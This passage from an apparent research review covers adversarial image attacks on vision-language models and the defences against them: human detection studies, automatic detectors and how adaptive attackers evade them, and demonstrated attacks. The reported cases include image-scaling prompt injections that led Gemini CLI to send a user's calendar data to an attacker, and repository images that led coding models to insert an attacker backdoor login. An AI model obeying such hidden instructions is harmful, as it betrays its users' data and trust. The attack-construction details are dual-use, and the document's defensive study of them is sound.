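These results suggest that people are somewhat less likely to notice natural-looking changes than pixel noise, but only when they can't compare the image with the original. Customers looking at a seller's product photo usually can't, because they have never seen another version. Noise is harder to notice in a famous news photograph, since many readers remember the original or can find it in seconds.

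### Noticing a change and recognising an attack

Participants in these studies judged whether an image was altered, suspicious or realistic. They could make any of these judgements without recognising that the image would mislead a model. For example, a driver may see the stains on AdvCam's stop sign and think that it needs cleaning, and a shopper can notice flattering light in a product photo without suspecting an attack. The photographs that Augustin and colleagues found on the web contain no alterations to notice, yet several models detect objects in them that are not there.

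Noise can also escape suspicion, because people may attribute speckle to heavy compression or a cheap camera. Test participants, unlike ordinary users, know that some of the images have been tampered with, so the detection rates for both families probably overstate how often people would do anything about an attack image. The gap is likely to be larger for natural-looking changes, since people accept dirt, shadows and colour filters as ordinary.

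Other experiments on VLM attacks also involved people but measured different things. Volunteers reported whether an object was absent from GHOST's images. The 154 people in *Visual Persuasion* chose between pictures, which shows whether an edit appealed to them, not whether they noticed it.

The model's answer can also reveal an attack, as Grok's mention of Air Jordans might have done. But the answer does not alert people when they ask about something they cannot judge for themselves, such as whether a watch is genuine.

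For VLMs, no study has directly compared how often people notice the two kinds of attack. Zhao's team tested people on noise attacks only, and the GHOST team on generated images only. Yao and colleagues compared PSI with M-Attack directly, but they judged the results with automatic scores and other models rather than people. A fair test would start both kinds of attack from the same photographs, adjust them until they misled the same closed model equally often, and mix the results with an equal number of clean pictures. Participants would not be told to look for attacks, and would see the model's answer beside each image, as a real user would.

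## Tests of automatic detectors and filters

Software can check every image uploaded to a service, while people look at only some of them. No program can recognise an attack directly, so each detector checks for a sign that attacks tend to leave, such as unusual statistics, an answer that changes when the image changes slightly, a description that does not fit the picture, or a series of nearly identical queries. Researchers tested the detectors below only on computed changes to images, mostly pixel noise. Whether a detector would also stop a staged photograph depends on the assumptions behind its design.

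### Unusual responses in the encoder

*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) uses a CLIP-type encoder to check whether an image has a normal pattern of similarities to a set of phrases.

1. The encoder compares the image with 70 general phrases about animals, vehicles, people, food, objects, scenes and plants.
2. A program condenses the 70 similarities into 43 numbers. Some describe how strongly the image matches each group of phrases. Others measure how far the pattern is from that of clean images, or how much it changes after a small shift, blur or change of contrast.
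3. A small neural network, trained on clean and attacked images, converts the 43 numbers into a score.

The distance from clean images is

R = (s − s̄)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − s̄)

where s lists the image's similarities to the phrases in one group, s̄ is the average of those lists over clean images, and Σ describes how the similarities usually vary together. Suppose that photographs which match "truck" usually match "bus" as well. An image that matches only one of them then gets a high R, even if neither similarity is extreme.

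The tests covered three collections of small images, three encoders and five attacks. The paper reports the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random attacked image scores higher than a random clean one. Guessing gives 50%. The AUC was above 95% in 41 of the 45 combinations. A detector trained only on PGD noise reached 90% to 99.8% on the other four attacks. In one setting, the detector caught 92.9% of attacked images and flagged 5% of clean ones. Each check took about 30 milliseconds, compared with 6 for a score that uses only the classifier's confidence. On one collection and encoder, though, that simpler score had the higher AUC against four of the five attacks.

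These attackers had white-box access to the encoder that the detector examines, and that encoder was used to classify images, not to supply input to a language model. Noise computed on other encoders to mislead a closed VLM may affect the examined encoder differently.

One of the five attacks warps the image slightly instead of adding noise. Detectors trained on that attack reached an AUC of at least 99%, so an attack can be detected even if it adds no noise. The method might therefore catch images made with gradient-guided diffusion, such as those of PSI, although the paper did not test any. A photograph straight from a camera is harder to catch, because the detector has learned to treat such images as clean. For example, there is no reason to expect a photograph of a box staged to look large to produce abnormal similarities.

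### Answers that change when the image changes

The measurements of stability under small changes improved that detector more than any other addition, and *VALD* (Kadvil, Fares and Tal, 2026) builds a four-step defence on the same idea. A photograph of a dog still shows a dog after it is cropped or blurred, but these changes can disrupt noise that depends on exact pixel values.

1. A program makes ten altered copies of the image, using large crops, masked pixels, blur and JPEG compression. The VLM's own encoder measures how similar each copy is to the original. If the average similarity is above a threshold, the model answers as usual. The researchers set the threshold so that 95% of known clean images pass.
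2. If the image fails, the VLM describes the original and all ten copies.
3. A text encoder compares the eleven descriptions. If they agree closely, the original description stands.
4. If they disagree, a language model that receives only the text merges them. It keeps what most descriptions mention and drops what appears in only one or two.

In the main test, with 1,000 photographs, three small open VLMs and three noise attacks, VALD detected 91.2% to 99.9% of the attacked images and flagged 4% to 7% of the clean ones. Most of the attacks it missed had failed, hardly changing the model's description. A description took 1.8 seconds without the defence, 1.9 seconds if the image passed VALD's first step and 22.9 seconds if it went through all four steps. SmoothVLM, an earlier defence that processes altered copies of every image, took 52.7 seconds.

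VALD also repairs the answer. The researchers scored each description by its similarity to one written by a person. LLaVA-1.5 scored 0.722 on clean photographs. The table shows its scores on attacked photographs when the copies were altered in different ways.

| How the copies are altered | MixAttack | M-Attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.440 | 0.360 |
| Crops only | 0.697 | 0.359 |
| Masked pixels only | 0.672 | 0.687 |
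| JPEG compression only | 0.707 | 0.701 |
| Blur only | 0.716 | 0.707 |
| VALD's mixture | 0.701 | 0.673 |

Cropping does not stop M-Attack, which uses random crops to improve transfer and so produces noise that survives this defence. Blur alone works better than the mixture of alterations against this attack. The mixture is still the safer choice against unknown attacks, since an attacker can prepare for any single alteration. *Self-Calibrated Consistency can Fight Back for Adversarial Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes sensitivity to changes of view as a key weakness of current attacks on CLIP, but M-Attack's resistance to cropping shows that attackers can remove part of that weakness.

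A misleading object or lighting effect is part of the depicted scene, so it survives these alterations. In GHOST's picture of a banana whose stem resembles the edge of a knife, the stem would probably look much the same in a large crop or a slightly blurred copy, so the image would pass the first step. Even if it did not, most of the eleven descriptions might mention a knife, and the merged description would then keep it.

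Kadvil and colleagues report a failure of this kind. They added heavy noise to copies of a photograph of two motorcycles. The model counted three motorcycles in most of the copies, so the final description also included three. They suggest that the model may have mistaken the visible edge of a car for part of another motorcycle. If so, real content in the scene made the error persist despite the noise, which is what an attacker using natural images wants.

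Small text is a partial exception, because blur or compression can make it unreadable and change the model's answer, but the same would happen with a genuine receipt. VALD's threshold is already sensitive to the type of image. A threshold set on one photo collection produced more false alarms on another.

### A picture drawn from the description

An earlier detector, *MirrorCheck* (Fares, Ziu and colleagues, 2024), checks whether the model's description fits the image. A text-to-image generator draws a new picture from the description, and one or more encoders measure how similar the new picture is to the original. If noise makes the model describe a bird as a rusty boat, the generator draws a boat, and the similarity is low.

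The researchers also tried a simpler test, which used CLIP to compare the image directly with the description. Its detection score was only 0.51 to 0.62, where guessing gives 0.5. A likely reason is that noise computed on a CLIP encoder also makes CLIP agree with the false description. MirrorCheck reduces this risk by comparing two pictures and using several encoders.

The tests used 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked images. Accuracy ranged from 62% to 99%, depending mainly on the victim model. In one setting with BLIP-2, the average similarity was 0.67 for clean images and 0.40 for attacked ones, and the detector was right 93% of the time. With MiniGPT-4, the averages were closer, at 0.58 and 0.49, and accuracy fell to 65.5%. A check took about 15 seconds, or 1.2 seconds with fewer drawing steps and slightly lower accuracy.

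For comparison, Fares and colleagues tested MagNet, which examines the image without using the model's answer. MagNet trains a network to reproduce clean images and flags any image that the network reproduces badly. It scored between 0.51 and 0.85.

MirrorCheck might catch some natural-image attacks. If PSI makes a model describe shoes as a giraffe, the picture generated from that description will look nothing like the original, so MirrorCheck will detect the attack unless it also misleads the encoders that compare the two images. A handwritten label can mislead the encoders too. If a note beside a clock makes a model call it a taxi, the generator produces a taxi, but a CLIP encoder that reads the note may also place the original photograph near images of taxis. An extra knife in a kitchen scene may change the overall similarity too little for MirrorCheck to detect.

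In other cases there is no wrong description to detect. A shopping agent that prefers a flattering photo may still describe it accurately, and an answer such as "Yes" contains almost no detail from which the generator could produce an image.

### Series of similar queries

A service can also look for attackers who test many variations of an image. It stores a short fingerprint of every image it receives, computed so that similar images have similar fingerprints, and compares each new fingerprint with recent ones. If one account sends many close matches within a short time, the service can slow its requests, stop answering or ask a person to investigate. Comparing fingerprints across accounts makes it harder for an attacker to avoid detection by opening several accounts.

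Detecting long runs of similar images would affect some attacks much more than others. VISTA-Victim uses 121 questions per photograph, Repeat-After-Me up to 1,600 versions of one document, and the printed-patch attack 10,000 queries, so all three produce such runs. A transfer attack such as M-Attack produces no such run.

Natural-image attackers can also avoid detection by testing on another model. A seller who does test on the victim model can photograph a box from many angles and against different backgrounds, which may produce quite different fingerprints. Honest use also causes false alarms, because people ask several questions about one photograph and robots send streams of nearly identical frames. Chen and colleagues tried seven defences against Repeat-After-Me, but not query monitoring, so its effect on that attack is inferred from the number of queries.

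### Removing noise without detecting it

A service can skip detection and clean every image before the model receives it. JPEG compression does this with little computation, by dividing the picture into small blocks and storing their fine detail less exactly. Diffusion-based purification, which is more thorough, adds random noise to the image and then uses a diffusion model to remove it, ideally along with the attacker's noise.

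The random noise must be strong enough to mask the perturbation. Diffusion models usually scale pixel values to between −1 and 1, where a change of 16/255 becomes about 0.125. In the mixture from the earlier example (0.89 times the photograph plus 0.45 times the noise), the perturbation shrinks to about 0.11, a quarter of the typical size of the noise. Edges and large shapes remain recognisable at that noise level, so the diffusion model can restore them. It has to guess at lost details such as small print, and may get them wrong.

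Xia and colleagues tested filters against the image-matching version of AttackVLM, which adds noise to images. On the open model UniDiffuser, JPEG compression lowered the attack's success rate from 90.7% to 38.1%, and DiffPure, a purification method, lowered it to 29.7%. Randomly resizing and padding the image takes almost no computation and did slightly better, at 27.8%. Their own attack, which uses diffusion-generated images, mostly still worked after JPEG compression and DiffPure. Random resizing and padding was again the most effective filter, but it still left a success rate of 57.5%.

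Filters do not always work this well against noise, as the small effect of JPEG compression on FOA-Attack showed. In *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) report still smaller effects. Their attack causes models that match images with captions to choose the wrong match, and random changes to the image lowered its success by at most 4.1 points. But the attack also replaces a word in the caption, which no image filter can undo, and any wrong match counts as a success. The result is therefore weak evidence that targeted noise would survive filtering equally well.

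An encoder trained to resist noise avoids the extra processing. Kadvil and colleagues tested LLaVA with one such encoder, FARE. It scored 0.672 on clean photographs, compared with 0.722 for the standard encoder. Under M-Attack at 16/255, FARE scored 0.517 and VALD scored 0.673.

None of these filters is designed to remove a misleading object, a printed label or evening light. A filter strong enough to do so would also remove legitimate content. Standardizing lighting and backgrounds before a comparison, as Cherep and colleagues did, and covering written text address particular cues more directly, but they also remove legitimate content.

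### What could catch a natural-looking attack

Detectors of generated images look for patterns that image generators leave in their output, or for invisible watermarks that some generators add. They could in principle flag the output of AdvDiffVLM, PSI or GHOST, and the edited product photos in *Visual Persuasion*. But a flag would show only that software had made or edited the picture. Many honest sellers use such software to replace a background, so a platform could not treat every flagged image as an attack.

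A camera or editing program can attach a signed provenance record to an image file, listing the device that took the picture and any later edits. The signature no longer matches if someone then changes the pixels without recording the change, so these records could expose both added noise and undeclared AI-generated edits. However, an attacker can delete the record, and platforms often remove such data when they process uploads, so a missing record is suspicious only on a platform that requires one.

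A camera photograph of a staged scene passes both checks, because no generator made it and its provenance record correctly lists a camera as the source. The same applies to a photograph of a sticky note on a clock or a printed sign beside a road. A provenance record doesn't show whether a picture's content will mislead a model.

A service could also compare the model's answer with a second model's. This works if the two models make different mistakes, but the transfer experiments show that they often make the same ones. For example, a comparison with GPT-4o's answers would have exposed only about a third of the images that GHOST computed using Qwen2.5-VL.

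A different kind of model, such as an object detector, may be a better check. GHOST counted an image as a success only if an object detector did not find the object, so comparing the VLM's answer with that detector's would necessarily expose every success. But an attacker who expected the check could search for images that mislead both models. The check would also raise a false alarm whenever the detector missed a real object that the VLM reported.

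Of these methods, only voting between models was tested in the studies here, and that test used noise. Fares and colleagues asked five VLMs about the same image and flagged it if their answers strongly disagreed. This method scored between 0.57 and 0.70, well below MirrorCheck in most settings. The closest evidence for natural-looking changes is how often models flagged PSI's images as manipulated, but that rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often they would flag ordinary photographs.

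Information from outside the picture may help more. If a staged photo makes a box look large, the dimensions in the listing contradict it, and if a sign marks a roof as safe, a robot can check with its distance sensors. Such checks do not depend on how the attacker made the image. However, each kind of decision needs its own check, and the outside information must come from someone other than the attacker.

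### False alarms when attacks are rare

Rare attacks cause the same problem for software as for a human moderator. If a hypothetical service receives one million images, including ten attacks, a detector that catches 95% of attacks and flags 1% of clean images would flag about 10,000 clean images and nine or ten attacks.

Attacks caught: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

False alarms: 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

The detector catches nine or ten attacks and raises about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in a thousand is real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.001%, whereas the detectors above flagged several per cent of clean images.

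Kadvil and colleagues measured the same effect with the detector VALD. About 96% of its alarms were correct when half of the images were attacks, but this share fell to 57% when 5% were attacks, even though the detector had not become worse.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the service does next. If it blocks the upload, it turns away 10,000 honest users to catch ten attacks. When VALD raises an alarm, it only spends more time on the image, and its descriptions of clean photographs were as good as those without the defence. At its lowest false-alarm rate, 4%, a million clean images would still produce 40,000 alarms. Each adds up to 21 seconds of processing, so together they could keep one graphics card busy for nearly ten days.

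Requiring two detectors to agree would reduce false alarms. If both had the rates in the invented example and made their mistakes independently, they would together raise about 100 false alarms and catch nine attacks. The reduction would be smaller in practice, because two detectors that both blur and crop the image are likely to err on the same unusual photographs.

### Attackers who know the detector

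An attacker who knows how a detector works can search for an image that misleads the model and also looks clean to the detector. The attacker adds a second term to the loss:

total loss = attack loss + λ · detection loss

The first term is low when the model gives the answer the attacker wants, and the second is low when the detector finds nothing unusual. The weight λ determines how much the search favours avoiding detection. If the detector randomly alters the image, the attacker averages the loss over many such alterations, as Qian and Kang did for resizing and padding.

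Vashagh and Razavi-Far ran such a test against their own detector. Its average AUC was 79.3% on one image collection and 83.8% on another, compared with 97% or more for the same type of encoder in the ordinary tests on those collections. Four simpler detectors averaged between 65% and 75%. The response profile is therefore harder to evade than the simpler methods, but an informed attacker still removes much of its advantage.

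MirrorCheck is designed to make this search harder by choosing its image generator and encoders at random for every check and slightly altering the encoders' weights. To attack it, Fares and colleagues trained a small network that carries gradients from the VLM to the image generator, since gradients cannot pass through written words. With the weights altered at the strongest setting, its accuracy under this attack rose from 71% with one encoder to 99% with ten. The test used only ten pairs of images, so the result needs a larger test. Even a detector that catches ten attacks out of ten could plausibly have a true detection rate as low as 74%.

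VALD's tests did not include an attack designed to withstand its full mixture of four alterations. M-Attack, which was designed to withstand only cropping, still made one of the four useless.

An attacker who knows nothing about the detector may still get past it by making many images. If the detector misses 5% of attack images, the attacker needs about 20 attempts on average to get one through. Computing 20 images takes a little over seven minutes at M-Attack's 22 seconds per image. This estimate assumes that attempts succeed independently and that the attacker can see which images the service accepts. It also assumes that the accepted images still mislead the model, which is doubtful for VALD, since most of the attack images it missed had little effect.

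## What has been observed in deployed products

Security researchers have demonstrated image attacks on several commercial products. These demonstrations show that the attacks can work outside a laboratory, but not that anyone has used them to steal or cheat. News coverage sometimes blurs the difference. TechRadar warned in the headline of *AI chatbot users beware* that hackers are hiding malware in images, but the article describes a security firm's demonstration.

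### Text that appears when a product shrinks an image

*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (Trail of Bits, 2025) disclosed a weakness in products from Google and Genspark. Trail of Bits made images that look harmless at full size but show readable instructions once the product has shrunk them for the model.

In the main demonstration, a user gives such an image to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line tool for its Gemini models. The model follows the hidden text and sends data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker. The user sees no preview of the shrunken image. The model also acts without asking for confirmation, which was the default setting of the add-on that connected it to other services. Trail of Bits also demonstrated the attack on Vertex AI Studio, Gemini's web interface and API, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark. Vertex AI Studio makes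 the attack harder to notice because it shows the user the full-size image.

The attack relies on aliasing, a false pattern that appears when a program samples a fine pattern too rarely. Suppose a picture has stripes that repeat every 10 pixels, and a program shrinks it by keeping every ninth pixel in each row. Each kept pixel then falls one pixel earlier in the stripe pattern than the one before. Ten kept pixels, which span 90 original ones, go through the pattern once, so the small image shows broad stripes that the original does not contain. To avoid this, the program would have to keep more than two pixels per repeat.

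An attacker can produce a chosen picture in the same way. If a program reduces a 4000 × 4000 image to 1000 × 1000 by keeping one pixel in 16, an attacker who sets only those pixels controls the entire small image and leaves 93.75% of the original untouched. Many programs blend neighbouring pixels instead, but often with unequal weights. Shrinking is then a fixed linear calculation,

y = Wx

where x is the original image, y is the shrunken one and W contains the weights. The attacker looks for an x that resembles an ordinary picture and for which Wx resembles the text. Changing the pixels with the largest weights has the most effect on y and leaves most of x alone.

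The idea of hiding one image inside another, so that it appears when a program shrinks the picture, predates VLMs. The Spanish blog post *Prompt Injection con Advesarial Preprocesing Attacks en Imágenes usando Anamorpher* (El lado del mal, 2026) traces it to a 2019 conference paper and shows a picture of sheep that becomes a white wolf when shrunk. Trail of Bits applied the method to models that can read and follow instructions.

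### What the scaling attack says about pixel attacks

The scaling attack needs neither the model's weights nor a surrogate model, because it depends only on the program that shrinks the image. The attacker has to know which program the product uses. Trail of Bits identified the program by sending test images, such as checkerboards and concentric circles, and examining the distortions. An ordinary account may give enough access to do this.

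This contradicts the simple claim that pixel attacks are impractical against closed products. The main weakness of noise computed on surrogate models is that it rarely produces an exact command. This attack avoids that problem because the pixels only have to deliver readable text, which the model then follows as instructions.

However, the attack doesn't fit neatly into either family. An attacker computes the pixel values, as in a noise attack, but some pixels may change by much more than 16/255 because they must take on the colours of the text and its background. The model reads a visual prompt injection in what looks to the user like an ordinary picture. Trail of Bits hid the text in dark areas of its pictures but did not report testing how often people notice the changes.

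The firm also did not report success rates. A model that can read a hidden instruction may still refuse to follow it, as in *Repeat-After-Me*, where unrevised text had low success rates. The demonstrations show that the attack can work on each named product, but not how often it would work on another user's account with different permissions.

### Recommended defences and the companies' responses

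Trail of Bits recommends that products limit the size of uploaded images instead of shrinking them. This would prevent the attack, although users would have to resize large photographs themselves. If a product must shrink images, the firm says it should show the user the version that the model receives. This preview does little for an agent that works unattended, because no one is there to look at it.

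The firm considers it more important to require the user's explicit confirmation before text in an image can trigger a sensitive action. This requirement also protects against text that is visible at full size. The firm does not recommend relying on a less vulnerable shrinking method, because the attack is not limited to the three common methods it studied.

Neither Trail of Bits' post nor SecurityWeek's *AI Systems Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via Image Scaling Attack* includes a response from Google or Genspark. Google's response to a different, text-based flaw in Gemini CLI gives some idea of its approach. According to SC Media, the security firm Tracebit reported that flaw on 27 June 2025 and Google released a fix on 25 July. Google said its security model for the tool centred on sandboxing, which isolates a program from the rest of the computer. A sandbox might not have prevented the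 calendar theft, because the data left through a service the user had deliberately connected.

### Hidden instructions in code projects

Later demonstrations targeted models that write software. DeepKeep (2026), a company that sells AI security products, announced an attack that places the image in a public code repository. When a user asks a model to build something based on that repository, the model retrieves the image. In one test, a developer asked for a simple information page, and the model also added a login system that gave the attacker administrator access.

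DeepKeep says the attack worked on GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5, with success rates that varied between models. It announced the results in a press release, and no independent team has confirmed them. The company also has a commercial interest in the finding. It claims that researchers have published little more than one paper on this type of attack, which is hard to reconcile with the many studies of instructions in images.

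Some of the text was nearly invisible, such as white on white, though the two shades must have differed slightly for the model to read it. Chen and colleagues found that such faint text failed on two of the three models they tested, and they expected an agent to give retrieved images less weight. If confirmed, DeepKeep's results would show that neither obstacle protects every recent model.

*Researchers hid a prompt injection inside a PNG* (Sood, 2026) reports similar research from the same month, in which a harmless-looking image could lead coding assistants to expose sensitive data.

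### How real phishers alter images

The best evidence about attackers with a motive comes from phishing, where criminals imitate a company's website to steal passwords. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) examines the records of a commercial phishing detector that uses several image classifiers, for example to identify logos and compare a page's appearance with the real site's.

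In July 2022, the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages that either imitated or belonged to the 40 most targeted sites. It marked 9,174 as uncertain, meaning a person had to check them. Two of the researchers looked through screenshots of these uncertain pages for possible adversarial examples. They stopped after finding 100 candidates in about 4,600 pages, or about 2% of those they viewed.

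| What the phishers had done | Pages |
|---|---|
| Changed the style of the company's name | 25 |
| Blurred the logo | 23 |
| Cropped the image | 20 |
| Left out the company's name | 16 |
| Left out the logo | 13 |
| Used a different logo | 12 |
| Stretched the logo | 11 |
| Added several forms or images | 10 |
| Added a background pattern | 8 |
| Disguised the words "log in" | 6 |
| Masked part of the page | 3 |

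The numbers add up to 147 because some pages used more than one method. None of these methods needs a gradient, and phishers have used some of them for decades to defeat software that reads text. As with natural-image attacks, anyone with an image editor could make the changes, although a blurred or stretched logo may look suspicious. The phisher's goal is easier than most of those in the VLM experiments, because any output works as long as the detector misses the imitation.

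The researchers examined only pages that made the detector uncertain, so they would have missed any attack that made it confidently accept a page. They also chose the candidates by eye, which works poorly for faint noise. Even with a random sample and perfect recognition, finding no gradient-based attack among 100 pages would be compatible with a true share of up to about 3%.

Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot be certain how the phishers made the pages, and say that only the attackers could settle the question. In the slides for a 2023 talk, their answer to whether real attackers compute gradients was "We cannot prove it (yet)". The evidence is therefore much weaker than the paper's title implies.

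### Why attackers choose simple methods

The researchers attribute this to cost, since an attacker who can get past a detector by blurring a logo has no reason to compute noise. Computing the noise may not be the main expense, however. The paper quotes the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who says it costs more to build a tool that produces many different attacks without a recognisable signature. This fits newer VLM attacks such as M-Attack, which compute the noise quickly and cheaply.

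The number of queries is a poor measure of the effort an attack takes, as a 2021 competition showed. Contestants had to alter ten phishing pages so that they looked the same but got past seven detectors. The winning team of two people needed 320 queries and made its last submission on day 42. The third-placed contestant needed 608 queries, but worked alone and finished on day 12. The fourth team used 9,982 queries, probably with automated software and little human effort. A VLM attack that needs more than a thousand queries may likewise take an attacker less effort than spending an afternoon staging a photograph, if the service allows that many queries.

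Services can make those queries harder. The same paper describes Facebook's spam defence, which checks for automated behaviour, fake or stolen accounts and unusual activity before a classifier examines the content. An attacker whose post disappears usually cannot tell which check stopped it, so repeatedly testing images on such a platform gives much less useful feedback than querying a model directly.

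Later papers repeat the claim about gradients, but for other kinds of system. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites Apruzzese and colleagues on the lack of concrete evidence that anyone has used gradients to evade network intrusion detection systems. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2023) points out that outsiders normally cannot see what these systems decide. That obstacle does not apply to a VLM that shows its answer to anyone who uploads an image.

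*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random changes, as in SimBA, instead of computing gradients. The scaling attack doesn't need the model's gradients either. So real attackers may still use pixel attacks even if they never compute a model's gradients.

### Eight supposed real-world cases

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, reviewed eight cases that others had presented as real attacks on machine learning. They count a case as real-world only if it happened outside academia, the affected organisation did not want it, and the person responsible intended harm. Most of the cases come from a public collection kept by MITRE, a research organisation.

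Five of the eight cases were tests or demonstrations, such as a printed patch on a hat that hides the wearer from face recognition. In the sixth, a face-recognition company leaked data that could have helped an attacker. In the seventh, Google accused Microsoft of copying its search results.

Only the remaining case involved criminals who used images to obtain money. They stole photographs, animated them with deepfake software and got past the face recognition of a Chinese government tax office. They then used the stolen identities to obtain $77 million. The images had to look like real faces, so this is closer to a natural-image attack than to pixel noise. But the system recognised the faces correctly and wrongly accepted a faked video as a live person. The case therefore provides little evidence about whether an ordinary-looking photograph can mislead a VLM about its content.

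The review probably undercounts simple attacks because it excluded cases from the MITRE collection that people carried out without an algorithm. That criterion would exclude a seller who stages a misleading photograph, so the review cannot show whether natural-image attacks are more or less common than attacks that use noise.

Raff and colleagues also explain why a company might reasonably leave a model unprotected. Suppose that a fraction p of requests are attacks, that every attack succeeds against a normal model with accuracy A, and that protection stops them but lowers accuracy by z. If all errors cost the same, protection is worthwhile only when

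z < A · p

If 1% of requests to a model with 95% accuracy are attacks, the protected model must be at least 94.05% accurate. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, the drop in accuracy must be less than 0.01 percentage points. This calculation leaves out the cost of training the protected model.

The result changes if attacks do more damage than ordinary errors, as Raff and colleagues acknowledge. If an attack costs r times as much as an ordinary error, the largest acceptable loss is

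z = r · p · A / (1 − p + r · p)

With one attack in 10,000 requests and r = 1,000, this gives about 8.6 percentage points. A wrong caption may do no more harm than any other error, but an agent that sends out a user's calendar can do far more. The case against protection is therefore weaker for agents than for the systems in the review. The researchers do recommend extra protection for banks, governments and companies that supply models to others.

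One of their technical reasons is also out of date for VLMs. They cite a study in which attacks with partial knowledge of the victim model succeeded at most 33% of the time. M-Attack-V2 has since succeeded far more often against several closed models, although by a lenient standard.

### Attackers who sent Google 100,000 prompts

Developers log what people send to their models, so they can find attacks that outsiders cannot. Android Authority's *Can you clone Gemini by asking it enough questions?* (2026) describes one that Google reported, in which attackers sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to learn how it reasons, apparently to train a competing model on the answers. Google says most such attempts came from private companies and researchers looking for a commercial advantage.

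The campaign did not involve misleading images, but it shows that some people with a motive will send far more queries than any of the query-based attacks on VLMs needed. Google says it detected the activity in real time and blocked the accounts involved, so an attacker willing to send that many queries may not be able to finish.

It also casts doubt on Raff and colleagues' view that stealing a model makes little sense because building one is easier. A copied model could in principle serve as a surrogate for noise attacks, but it might not be a good one, because a model trained on Gemini's written answers would not inherit Gemini's image encoder.

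### What missing records can show

Apruzzese and colleagues also searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that held more than 1,600 reports in August 2022. Searching for "evasion" returned two results, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. They found no evidence of an incident involving adversarial examples. The search predates today's VLM agents, so it cannot show how often people attack them. A keyword search can also miss relevant cases, since a victim might report stolen data without knowing that an image caused the theft.

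An attack enters such a database only if someone notices the harm, traces it to an image and publishes the case. Suppose that victims notice one attack in ten, investigators trace one in five of those to an image, and companies publish one in four of the traced cases. The chance that a given attack leaves a public record is then

0.1 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.005

If each attack has a 0.5% chance of leaving a record, the probability that 200 attacks leave none is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%. That probability falls to 5% at about 600 attacks. The 0.5% rate is invented, but it shows why we can use an empty database to rule out a large number of attacks only if most attacks leave a record.

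How strongly a lack of reports suggests that attacks are rare depends on what the attack does. If images regularly caused agents to empty bank accounts, victims would complain and some investigators would probably find the cause, so a lack of reports would be fairly good evidence. It is much weaker evidence when the attack makes a shopping agent choose a slightly worse product because of its photo. The buyer may never learn of the better choice, and the seller has no reason to mention it.

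The type of image also affects what an investigator can find later. A company that keeps the uploaded file can shrink it again to look for hidden text, or test it for computed noise. A staged photograph contains neither, so even with the original file and the model's answer, an investigator may be unable to tell whether the seller planned the mistake.
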